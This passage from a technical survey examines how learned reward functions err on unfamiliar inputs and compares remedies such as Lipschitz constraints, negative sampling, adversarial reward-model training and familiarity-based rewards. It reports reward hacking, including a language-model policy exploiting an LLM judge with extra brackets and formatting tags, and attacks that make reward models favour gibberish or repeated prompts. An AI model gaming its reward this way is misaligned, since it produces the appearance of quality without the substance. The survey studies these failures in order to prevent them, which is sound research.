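Those experiments trained Qwen language models on three kinds of reward. For general instructions, the reward model learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4.1-Nano, which also judged the results. For school mathematics, the reward came either from a small language model that saw the correct answer or from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. The table gives the win rate for instructions and the accuracy for mathematics, in percent:

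| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
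| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. Exploitation was clearest when the larger model was trained on the judge's scores without a penalty, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. In the corresponding run with the smaller model, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and formatting tags, and the policy gradient grew as this began.

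Another experiment measured the reward model's accuracy during training, with a larger reward model supplying the true labels. The researchers replaced the KL penalty's reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. After each replacement the gradient jumped and later shrank, and as it shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell. Replacing the reference policy raised the win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, but it did not improve the larger of two Qwen models.

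These results are more relevant to frozen rewards than the robot experiments are, because the rewards did not adapt to the policies during training. The policies already produced fluent text at the start and trained for a limited time. The penalty does not correct the reward network's errors, so a policy trained without it could still exploit them.

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), a theoretical paper on offline inverse reinforcement learning, makes a Lipschitz assumption that limits how fast the reward changes with the network's parameters. This assumption helps to prove properties of training, but it does not limit how fast the reward changes between a familiar state and an unfamiliar one.

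### Choosing a distance

Every bound in terms of $K$ depends on how distances between inputs are measured. If the input is a robot's position, for example, a slope of 1 per meter is a slope of 0.01 per centimeter. Orsini and colleagues found that the effect of a regularizer sometimes depended strongly on whether they rescaled the discriminator's inputs, as one would expect if rescaling changes the distances that the regularizer depends on.

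The usual measure of distance between images is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values, which can make the Lipschitz constraint almost useless. The earlier weighted sum of 10,000 pixels has a gradient of length 1, so it already satisfies $K = 1$. The small pixel changes that add 5 to its reward also move the image by a distance of 5, so the constraint permits them.

Small objects cause the opposite difficulty. Suppose the goal in an 11-by-11 image like those of Michaud and colleagues is one pixel that differs from the background by 0.5. Erasing it can change the true reward by 1, so a correct network needs $K \ge 2$. An image that differs from the original by 0.5 in all 121 pixels is at a Euclidean distance of 5.5. With $K = 2$, the constraint would let the two images' rewards differ by 11, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

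Counting changed words is a poor way to measure the distance between two texts, because inserting "not" can reverse an answer's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between a language model's hidden representations instead, which may reflect meaning better. They note that even this may not suit mathematics, where one could argue that only a single answer in a particular format deserves any reward, in which case the true reward would change sharply between very similar texts.

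Measuring distance between hidden representations can also make the constraint trivial. A scalar head is linear in the representation, so its Lipschitz constant in that distance is the length of its weight vector. Every reward model with such a head therefore already satisfies a constraint of this kind, even if it gives optimized nonsense high scores. To rule out those scores, the constraint would also have to limit how far a change in the text can move the representation.

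Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, which doesn't require a formula for distance. This treats the distance between paraphrases as zero and leaves all other distances unspecified. It can remove a preference for one wording over another, but it does not limit the score of a response that isn't a paraphrase of anything in the data.

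## Training on artificial negative examples

A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast a learned reward can change outside the data, but it allows a rise as readily as a fall. Negative sampling supplies the missing direction. Developers generate inputs that the data do not contain, assign each one a low target, and add the network's error on these targets to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim q}\left[\left(\hat r(\tilde x) - t(\tilde x)\right)^2\right]$$

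Here $q$ is the procedure that generates the artificial inputs $\tilde x$, $t$ is the target, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term.

A network trained on comparisons has no absolute reward targets, so developers pair an artificial response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and mark the ordinary one as preferred. These pairs also set the rewards of unfamiliar responses relative to those of familiar ones.

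The low target is a guess, because nobody has judged the artificial input. If the input's true reward is high, the example is a false negative, a good input labeled as bad.

### The cost of a decaying target

A common choice is to let the target decay with distance from the data. If noise moves a data point $x_i$ by a distance $d$, a Gaussian decay of width $\sigma$ gives the new input the target $\hat r(x_i)\,e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$. In the task with positions from 0 to 10, the true reward is $3 - |x-3|$ and the data end at $x = 2$, where the reward is 2. With $\sigma = 1$, negatives made from this last data point have the following targets:

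| Position | True reward | Straight-line extrapolation | Decaying target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 10 | -4 | 10 | 0.00 |

An agent that follows a network fitted to these targets goes to $x = 2$ and earns 2, while one that follows the straight line goes to $x = 10$ and earns -4. But the negatives lower the target at the best position, $x = 3$, to 0.74, although the true reward there is 3. If a wall stopped the agent at $x = 3$, it would earn 3 by following the straight line and only 2 by following the decaying target.

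The penalty grows if the other data points generate negatives too. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and starts equally often from every position between 0 and 2. Many negatives that land at $x = 3$ come from more distant positions with lower rewards, so the average target there is only about 0.27. Some negatives also land among the data. At $x = 1$ the average target for negatives is about 0.78, so training on them pulls the learned reward below the correct value of 1 given in the data.

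The decay also depends on the zero point of the reward. If every reward were 10 higher, the target at $x = 3$ would be $12 \cdot 0.37 \approx 4.4$, which corresponds to -5.6 on the original scale. If a data point has a negative reward, a decay toward zero raises the target instead of lowering it. The method therefore suits rewards that cannot fall below zero.

### Noise around demonstrations

*SR-Reward* uses a reward of this kind, which it computes from demonstrations alone. The successor representation of a state and action is a list of the features that the expert is expected to encounter from there on, with later ones discounted. If $\phi(s,a)$ lists the current features, it satisfies

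$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[M(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the expert's next state and action. The reward is the length of this list as a vector, $\hat r(s,a) = \|M(s,a)\|_2$.

Suppose the expert walks from A through B to C and stays there, with one feature per state, no action features and $\gamma = 0.9$. The representation is $(1, 0.9, 8.1)$ at A, $(0, 1, 9)$ at B and $(0, 0, 10)$ at C. The reward is the length of this vector, so it rises from about 8.2 at A to 9.1 at B and 10 at C, where the expert ends up. *SR-Reward* interprets the length as a count of the expert's visits, but in this example the entries add up to 10 in every state, so the length measures how concentrated the expert's future visits are. The paper leaves a theoretical justification to later work.

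On states that the expert never enters, the network has to extrapolate. To lower the rewards there, each training step adds normally distributed noise to a recorded state and action, which gives $\tilde s$ and $\tilde a$. It then computes

$$\alpha = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(s,a) - \phi(\tilde s,\tilde a)\|_2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and adds $\left(\hat r(\tilde s,\tilde a) - \alpha\,\hat r(s,a)\right)^2$ to the loss. (The paper calls the decay Gaussian but prints the distance without a square. At a distance of 1, both versions give the same value.) The policy also trains on the perturbed pairs, with their lower rewards and the original next state.

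The strength of the penalty depends on the encoder, because the distance is measured between the features it produces. The state features are never negative and always add up to 1, so the features of two states can be at most $\sqrt 2$ apart. For the simulated walking and running robots, the researchers set $\sigma = 3$. By the printed formula, a perturbed state with an unchanged action keeps at least $e^{-\sqrt2/9}$, or about 85%, of the original reward. For the robot hand and gripper tasks, they set $\sigma = 0.3$, which allows the target to fall almost to zero.

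In a two-dimensional maze with ten demonstrations, the network trained without negatives gave high rewards to many positions far from the expert's path. When negatives were added, the high rewards followed the path. Another test added noise to expert trajectories in Relocate, a task for a simulated hand. The network trained without negatives gave the noisy trajectories nearly the same return as the originals, while the one trained with negatives gave them a clearly lower return at a noise level of 0.1 and a much lower return at higher levels. This test closely resembles the training task, because training used the same kind of noise and, for this group of tasks, the same size.

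The policies learned offline. The table averages the published scores for one learning algorithm, SparseQL, with expert performance at about 100:

| Tasks | Imitating the expert's actions | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four walking and running robots | 93 | 97 | 93 |
| Four robot hand tasks | 97 | 85 | 104 |
| Three gripper tasks | 54 | Not available | 73 |

The learned reward was a good substitute for the true one in these tasks. But for each run, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest true return, which a designer without the true reward could not do. The policies also trained only on recorded states and slightly perturbed ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how the learned reward behaves on states far from the recorded ones. On the gripper tasks, training without negative examples gave similar or worse performance.

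*SR-Reward* warns that its negative examples guard against reward errors only near the demonstrations. Even with negative sampling, a new agent trained on the frozen reward for a million steps in the live HalfCheetah environment did notably worse than one trained on the true reward.

When states have many dimensions, noise covers even this neighborhood unevenly. If a state has 100 coordinates and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all negatives lie about 1 away from the original state. A policy that drifts by 3 along a single coordinate reaches a state that this noise would almost never produce. Making the noise large can hurt performance, as the researchers found on a cube-stacking task. They advise setting the noise to about the median standard deviation of the coordinates in the demonstrations and choosing $\sigma$ three to seven times as large, so that slightly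 perturbed but useful behavior keeps some of its reward.

### Rollouts of a learned model

Random noise can also produce a robot pose that no sequence of actions could reach. A learned model of the environment generates more realistic negatives, because it predicts the states that the current policy would visit.

CLARE, the method of Yue and colleagues, combines such rollouts with expert recordings and a second set of recordings of lower quality. Its reward network minimizes

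$$L = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all recordings}}[w\,\hat r] + Z\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r^2]$$

The first two terms work as in maximum-entropy learning, with rollouts in place of real policy samples. The third term raises the reward on individual recordings where the weight $w$ is positive and lowers it where $w$ is negative. The squared term keeps rewards from growing without limit. $Z$, which is 1 plus the average weight, balances the upward and downward pushes.

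The effect on a single input is easiest to see in a simplified case. Let $p_D$ be its weighted share of the recordings and $p_\pi$ its share of the rollouts. If the squared term averages over an equal mix of the two, the best reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{p_D - p_\pi}{p_D + p_\pi}$$

This is 1 for inputs that occur only in the recordings, -1 for those that occur only in rollouts, and 0 for those equally common in both. Again, inputs that occur in neither have no term in the loss.

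The weights depend on how well the model predicts each recorded move. Yue and colleagues train seven networks to predict the next state, keep the best five, and measure uncertainty by the largest spread any of the five predicts. If the uncertainty at an expert move exceeds a threshold $u$, the move's weight exactly cancels the upward push from the expert term. CLARE then distributes this push equally over all recorded moves whose uncertainty is below the threshold.

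For example, suppose there are 5,000 expert moves and 5,000 moves from other recordings, and the model is uncertain about 1,000 of the expert moves and confident about 8,000 moves in total. The 1,000 uncertain expert moves, a fifth of the expert total, lose their push. Each confident expert move then gets nine times as much push as a confident move from the other recordings. So even behavior that the expert demonstrated can lose its reward because the model predicts it poorly.

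CLARE alternates between training the policy and training the reward network. The policy trains in the model on five-step rollouts that start from recorded states, and the reward network then takes five small gradient steps. The network keeps learning from stored earlier rollouts, so a mistake remains a negative example after the policy stops making it. CLARE converged within an hour on one computer.

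Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots with three mixtures of recordings. It had the highest true return of six methods in 11 of the 12 combinations. Another comparison shows which additional recordings helped (the entries are true returns):

| Robot | 5,000 expert moves | With 5,000 random moves | With 5,000 medium-quality moves | With 5,000 more expert moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
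| Walker2d | 2,858 | 2,974 | 3,613 | 4,991 |
| Hopper | 1,886 | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 |
| Ant | 1,978 | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,714 | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 |

Random moves hardly helped, and they hurt on HalfCheetah, although they presumably covered many states that the expert avoids. Medium-quality moves were almost as useful as expert moves on Ant and HalfCheetah.

More conservatism did not always increase return. The middle of three thresholds gave the highest return in 9 of the 12 combinations, and the strictest did in the other 3. The researchers selected the threshold by true return, so the main results again rely on information that designers usually lack. A version trained without the weights $w$ performed worse, but it still lowered the reward on rollouts, so the comparison measures the value of the weights, not the negative examples.

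Yue and colleagues trained a new agent on the finished reward in the real environment, which is the most relevant test for a frozen reward. They report that the agent learned well, and more steadily than with the true reward, which they attribute to the penalty on risky states. This result is better than the one in *SR-Reward*, but the data and learning algorithms differed, so the source of the negative examples may not explain the difference.

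The theory behind CLARE bounds how much worse the policy is than the expert. One term in the bound is the model's average error along the policy's path, multiplied by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 198 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With rewards between -1 and 1, the average reward per step of two policies can differ by at most 2, so the bound gives no information once the model's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds about 0.01. The bound also applies only to the trained policy and does not constrain the reward of states that are in neither the recordings nor the rollouts.

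Long rollouts would cover more states, but the model's errors accumulate along the way. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept less coverage and predict only one step ahead. They lower estimated returns, not rewards, at each predicted state in proportion to

$$\frac{d(s)}{d_D(s)} - 1$$

where $d(s)$ is the state's share of the predictions and $d_D(s)$ its share of the data. This creates a band of low values around the recordings. Chen and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, the average estimate over the predicted states is no higher than the true average. The proof requires every predicted state to occur in the data, however, so it does not cover states that are entirely new.

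### Failures found by search

Random negative examples can miss the errors that matter in a language reward model. The reward model that scored optimized nonsense above real answers already gave random text low scores, so training it on random strings would hardly have changed it. Searching for bad responses that the model scores highly produces more useful examples.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* calls its method Adv-RM. It trains a language model to exploit a target reward model $\hat r_1$ while a second reward model $\hat r_2$ serves as a check. The attacking model receives

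$$\begin{cases} \hat r_1(x,y) - \lambda\,\hat r_2(x,y) & \text{if } \hat r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ \hat r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the average reward of ordinary responses to the prompt and $C$ is large enough to make the lower case always worse. The researchers keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one with an above-average ordinary response, mark the ordinary response as preferred, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. Then they train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

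Before this treatment, reward models were easy to exploit. In one test, an attack met a strict criterion for success if the target model gave the response an above-average reward while a gold reward model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. 93% of attacks on the training prompts and all attacks on new prompts met this criterion. The attack also worked on three leading reward models, where people confirmed between 79% and 100% of the examples. One model rewarded responses that only repeated the prompt, another rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third rewarded text without punctuation.

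After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary ones, although their best performance was only slightly higher. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more than 1,000 negatives made the policies worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacks because they are too similar to one another.

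Adv-RM uses no human labels for its negatives, so any false negatives come from the second reward model. The disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (-0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacking model's responses (-0.70). So extreme disagreement is a much better sign of a bad response than mild disagreement. The search misses bad responses that both models give a high reward.

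Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, replace the second reward model with a language model that has learned to write bad responses. To train it, their method, REFORM, swaps the preferred and rejected responses in the data. At each position, REFORM takes this model's five most likely next tokens and chooses the token $v$ with the highest

$$\hat r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

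where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\pi^-$ is the model trained on the swapped data. The result should be a bad response with a high reward. In one example, a misspelled explanation of how to steal personal data scored 6.03, while the two original answers in the dataset scored 3.38 and 2.84.

REFORM also searches for good responses that receive low rewards, using tokens proposed by a model trained on the normal preferences. It found a misspelled refusal to help with a prank. The refusal scored -3.56, while an answer that suggested putting cat litter in someone's shampoo scored 0.73. REFORM then adds training pairs that rank the refusal above that answer. This corrects rewards that are too low, which the other methods in this section do not search for.

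Pathmanathan and Huang build these variants from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expect to have the most influence. The new pairs make each of the two datasets about 10% larger. The researchers tested robustness by making test responses wordier, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. On average, accuracy fell less for the retrained reward models than for ordinary ones, except when harmful words were capitalized. On unchanged responses, accuracy was slightly lower after retraining, dropping from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These differences could be due to chance, since there were only 512 test pairs.

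The original data have to remain in the training set. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on unchanged responses fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

RRM, a simpler method that both papers use for comparison, produces useful negatives for language without searching for them. It pairs a prompt with responses written for other prompts. These off-topic responses never fooled the reward model in the Adv-RM tests, but training on them still made policy training more stable, though less so than Adv-RM did. RRM also needs far more data, and it enlarged the training sets eightfold in Pathmanathan and Huang's comparison.

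### Altered robot videos

Researchers can also make artificial failures from recordings of successful robot attempts, without running the robot again. For example, reversing a video of a gripper lifting a cup shows the cup going back down, and a network that estimates progress can learn to lower its output as the cup descends. Pairing the original video with an instruction for a different task gives a negative example for that instruction.

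Such examples could be most useful when one reward network has to cover many tasks with few demonstrations of each. In this setting, *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of demonstrations to learn a reward conditioned on a written instruction, then uses that reward to adapt a policy to new variations of the tasks without new demonstrations. The paper reports scores up to 2.4 times those of other methods on measures of how well the reward generalizes, and says the method improved real-world two-armed robot policies by a factor of five. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of any one type of training example.

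Reversal creates false negatives when there is more than one way to succeed. A reversed video of someone opening a drawer shows the drawer being closed, so the low reward target is correct only for the instruction to open it. If a robot has to put a cup down briefly to get a better grip, a network trained on reversals may give a low reward to this necessary step. Some reversals are physically impossible, such as water flowing from a glass back into a bottle, but a policy will never reach those states, so their rewards hardly matter.

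### Coverage, false labels and cost

| Negatives | Region covered | Likely false negatives | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, *SR-Reward* | Close to the demonstrations | Slightly different but equally good actions | One more reward computation per example |
| Model rollouts, Yue and colleagues | Up to five predicted steps from a recorded state | Good behavior missing from the recordings | A model of the environment and repeated policy training |
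| Trained attacker, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* | High-reward responses on which two reward models disagree | Good responses that the second model underestimates | 672 GPU hours instead of 224 |
| Guided text generation, Pathmanathan and Huang | Fluent variants of bad responses | Good responses from the model trained on swapped data | A search at every token and training from scratch |
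| Altered videos | Variations of recorded motions | Reversible tasks and necessary steps backward | Little, because no new recordings are needed |

The most useful negative examples are inputs that an optimizer would choose. The attacker in Adv-RM searches for them directly. CLARE finds them if the policy can reach them in a short rollout, and noise produces them only by chance.

The same focus on high rewards makes false negatives more harmful. An unfamiliar response may have a high learned reward because it is better than the data, and the search cannot directly detect this. When people checked the attacks on the largest of the three leading reward models, they either rejected the example or saw no clear difference in quality in about a fifth of cases. Those pairs would have had wrong or meaningless labels as training data. A thousand pairs are few enough for people to review, and Pathmanathan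 and Huang suggest collecting human preferences on the generated responses.

False negatives are harder to avoid when the negative examples come from noise or rollouts, because these methods treat distance from the recordings as evidence of low reward. This keeps a policy close to the expert, but policies trained on ranked demonstrations have outperformed the demonstrations, and to do so they needed high rewards for behavior that none of the demonstrations contained.

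### Combining negatives with a smoothness constraint

A single negative fixes the target at only one point, and a flexible network can still give a high reward right next to it. If the network also has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, a negative at $\tilde x$ with a target of $t$ limits the reward everywhere else:

$$\hat r(x) \le t + K\,d(x,\tilde x)$$

In the task with positions from 0 to 10, suppose $K = 1$ and the network fits the data exactly. A negative with a target of 0 at $x = 4$ lowers the highest possible reward at $x = 10$ from 10 to 6. A second at $x = 8$ lowers it to 2. With both negatives, no position can score above 2, so no unfamiliar position can score higher than the one at the edge of the data. Neither the constraint alone nor the two negatives alone could guarantee this.

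Smoothness also spreads the error of a false negative to nearby states. The true reward at $x = 4$ is 2, but the target there is 0. This target forces the learned reward at $x = 3$ down to 1, although the true reward there is 3.

Two negatives are enough here because there is only one coordinate. With 100 coordinates, a grid with two negatives along each would contain $2^{100}$ negatives, about $10^{30}$.

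## Reward functions designed to be low away from the data

Designers can choose a formula that makes the reward fall as inputs become less familiar, instead of adding negative examples. The three methods in this section start from demonstrations and differ mainly in how they measure familiarity.

### Prediction error as a measure of familiarity

If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others can teach an agent to imitate the expert. In *Random Expert Distillation*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) start from this idea but note that it fails when actions are continuous, because an agent would almost never find the right one by chance. They therefore need a reward that falls gradually as actions get further from the expert's.

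Their method, RED, uses two networks. The target network $f$ keeps its random starting weights, and the predictor $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the target's output on the expert's states and actions. The reward depends on how badly the predictor does:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \exp\left(-\sigma_1\,\|\hat f(s,a) - f(s,a)\|^2\right)$$

The researchers choose $\sigma_1$ so that most demonstrated inputs score close to 1. No input can score above 1, because a squared error is never negative.

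Away from the demonstrations, nothing trains the predictor to match the target. If both are ReLU networks, each eventually follows a straight line along any ray from the origin. The squared error then grows without limit and the reward tends to 0, unless the two lines have the same slope.

We cannot tell from this argument how far outside the data the reward starts to fall. Suppose the demonstrations cover positions from 0 to 2 and the target's output is $|x-5|$. The predictor learns $5-x$, which equals the target's output up to $x = 5$, so every position up to 5 gets a reward of 1. With $\sigma_1 = 1$, the reward then drops to 0.02 at $x = 6$. Giving the target a second output, $|x-3|$, lowers the reward at $x = 4$ from 1 to 0.02.

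Wang and colleagues describe this weakness in general terms. Given enough data, the kernel method behind their approach can identify exactly which inputs belong to the support. A neural network's error should be zero on the support, but it can also be zero elsewhere. More random outputs make this less likely but don't rule it out. A predictor that trained too well could copy the target everywhere and give every input a reward of 1, though this did not happen with ordinary gradient training.

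On five simulated robots, Wang and colleagues used four demonstrations each and compared RED with GAIL, which trains a discriminator alongside the policy. The table gives the true return and its standard deviation over 50 evaluation runs:

| Robot | RED | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,626 ± 4 | 3,614 ± 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,072 ± 85 | 4,516 ± 549 |
| Reacher | -10 ± 5 | -32 ± 40 |
| Walker2d | 4,481 ± 21 | 4,878 ± 2,848 |
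| Ant | 3,553 ± 349 | 3,187 ± 904 |

RED's returns varied much less than GAIL's, probably because its reward stays fixed while the policy trains. The experiment therefore also tests a frozen reward on a new policy, which most studies of discriminators don't do. But a reward near zero everywhere outside the data gives an untrained policy little guidance. On HalfCheetah and Ant, RED had to start from a policy that already imitated the expert's actions, while GAIL could start from a random one.

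In a driving simulator with a single human demonstration, RED's policies covered an average of 4,825 units before a collision, out of a possible 7,485, while GAIL's covered 795. RED gave collisions and near-collisions a reward of almost zero. Its agents also received an extra penalty for ending an episode in an unfamiliar state, which may explain part of the lead over GAIL. With the same penalty, an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, reached 4,378, so RED's random target may matter less than the general approach of rewarding familiar states.

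### A reward computed from a cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, first train a policy $q$ to copy the expert's actions, which is called behavioral cloning. They then compute the reward from the clone's probabilities:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{q(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$$

Here $p$ is the prior, a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, and $\alpha$ sets the scale of the reward. Suppose there are four actions and $\alpha = 1$. In a familiar state, the clone gives the expert's action a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. The expert's action earns a reward of $\log(0.97/0.25) = 1.36$, and any other action earns -3.22. In an unfamiliar state, the clone should return to the prior, so every action earns $\log 1 = 0$.

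The formula comes from assuming that the expert maximizes its return minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the prior. If $V(s)$ is the best value of this objective from state $s$, the expert's policy satisfies

$$\alpha \log \frac{q(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the true reward shaped by the potential $V$, so a perfect clone would give a reward with the same best policy as the true one. Outside the data, a reward of 0 does not distinguish between actions, whether the state is harmless or disastrous.

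An agent that acts like the clone earns 1.22 per step on average in the familiar state and nothing in an unfamiliar one, so it gains by returning to the data. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), which uses this reward to improve large robot policies, also describes it as encouraging a return to the demonstrations. But a new agent that acts at random loses 2.08 per step in the familiar state and would do better to leave. Watson and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the clone, but it could arise if an agent were trained from scratch on the same reward.

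### How stationary features return a policy to its prior

An ordinary network doesn't return to the prior outside its data. Suppose actions range from -1 to 1, and the prior's density is therefore 0.5. If the clone's actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the most likely action gets a reward of 2.77. If the network extrapolates to a standard deviation of 0.01 in an unfamiliar state, the most likely action gets 4.38, more than any demonstrated action. When Watson and colleagues tried ordinary networks, the rewards varied so much that training became numerically unstable, and they could not complete the comparison.

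They solve this by giving the policy's last layer periodic activations, such as sine waves with many random frequencies. What the policy learns at one input affects another according to how well the waves at the two inputs line up. For $m$ frequencies $\omega_i$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and inputs a distance $d$ apart, this similarity is about

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_i d) \approx e^{-d^2/2}$$

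The similarity between two inputs is 1 when they are the same, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Features like these are called stationary because the similarity depends only on the distance between the inputs. Far from the demonstrations, the waves cancel out and the policy returns to the mean and spread it had before training.

The cancellation is only approximate. The last layer for the walking and running robots has 256 frequencies, which leaves a typical remainder of about 0.04 at any distance. The theory requires random frequencies, but the researchers train them because this fits the demonstrations better.

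Watson and colleagues continue to update the reward during policy training to keep agents from exploiting such errors. The updates raise the reward on demonstrations and lower it on the agent's own experience, and they were crucial when there were few demonstrations. Because the reward kept changing, the main results on robots are not evidence of how a frozen reward behaves.

### Energies learned from noisy demonstrations

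A third method learns the direction back to the data. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) proposed fitting an energy function, which measures how typical an input is of the expert, and using it as a fixed reward. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for recordings that show how a body moves but not the actions that produced the movement.

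They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a recorded transition $x$, giving $\tilde x$, and train the energy network $e$ so that its slope points back to the original:

$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\, e(\tilde x, \sigma) \approx \frac{x - \tilde x}{\sigma^2}$$

With this sign convention, higher energy means closer to the data. For a single demonstration at $x = 2$, the solution is $-(\tilde x-2)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Training determines only the slope, so the constant is arbitrary, much like the zero point of a reward learned from comparisons. NEAR therefore makes the reward fall with distance from the data, but doesn't set the reward of an unfamiliar state to a known value.

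With $\sigma = 1$, the reward falls by 0.5 between $x = 2$ and $x = 3$, but almost no noisy examples land near $x = 10$, so the network has to extrapolate there. With $\sigma = 4$, the examples do reach $x = 10$, but the reward falls by only 0.03 between 2 and 3. Diwan and colleagues use 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01. Training starts at the highest level and moves to a lower one when the policy's return has risen enough, or back to a higher one if the return falls. Their proof that the reward is smooth covers only the region that the noise reaches.

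They trained the energy network first and then a new policy for a simulated humanoid. The table compares the result with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a discriminator method. The entries are average pose errors in meters over five training runs, so lower is better:

| Motion | Recorded clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
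| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR's motions were closer to the expert's in most tasks by a measure of smoothness. It did clearly worse when there was only one clip, which Diwan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating a whole distribution from so little data. A discriminator, by contrast, only has to separate two sets of examples.

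The return often dropped when the noise level changed. The researchers think this happened because the narrower noise no longer covered some of the policy's movements. That explanation fits poorly with their definition of the energy, which uses a single network for all levels and divides its output by $\sigma$. Each switch to a narrower level therefore multiplies every energy by about 1.17 and leaves their order unchanged. Switching levels also made little difference for walking and running.

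The experiment tests only a limited range of unfamiliar states. Each episode started from a recorded pose and ended if the humanoid fell, and the evaluation used the 20 episodes with the highest reward.

*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) criticizes both energy methods for learning the reward and the policy in separate stages when one denoising process could supply both.

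### Errors in measuring familiarity

All three methods use a neural network to detect whether an input is familiar, and that network can be wrong outside the data. In RED, the predictor may happen to match the target on an unfamiliar input. In the method of Watson and colleagues, an ordinary network compresses the state to a few numbers before the periodic layer. If it maps an unfamiliar state to the same numbers as a familiar one, the unfamiliar state receives the familiar state's rewards. Energy networks have to extrapolate beyond the range of the noise used in training.

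The consequences of a mistake in the reward depend on whether the reward has a maximum. In RED, a mistake can at most give an unfamiliar input the same reward as a demonstration, so an agent that already behaves like the expert has little to gain from it. An agent that finds that input before it learns to behave like the expert may stay there. The reward computed from a cloned policy can rise far above its values on the data if the policy becomes too certain, which designers can prevent by setting a minimum spread for its actions. None of the three works reports a direct search for unfamiliar inputs with high rewards, so it is unclear how often an optimizer could find such mistakes.

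### Familiar behavior can still be bad

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not measure how good a state is. In the task with positions from 0 to 10, demonstrations that cover 0 to 2 make positions 0 and 2 equally familiar, although their true rewards are 0 and 2. An agent that maximizes familiarity has no reason to look for the best position, $x = 3$, because that position is unfamiliar. The agent also copies the expert's mistakes as readily as the successes.

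Diwan and colleagues observed a related failure, in which the policy tends to get stuck in locally optimal behavior if the recordings contain a movement and its reverse about equally often. An agent can collect a high reward by going back and forth, since both movements are in the recordings. Including the action in the reward function's input can help, but only if the expert's actions show which way to go.

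Wang and colleagues also point out that an expert who acts randomly may eventually try every action in every state. With unlimited data, every state-action pair would then be familiar, and RED's reward would be flat. They argue that behavioral cloning would work well enough in this case, without a reward.

### Small datasets, large inputs and changed environments

| | RED | Cloned-policy reward | NEAR |
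|---|---|---|---|
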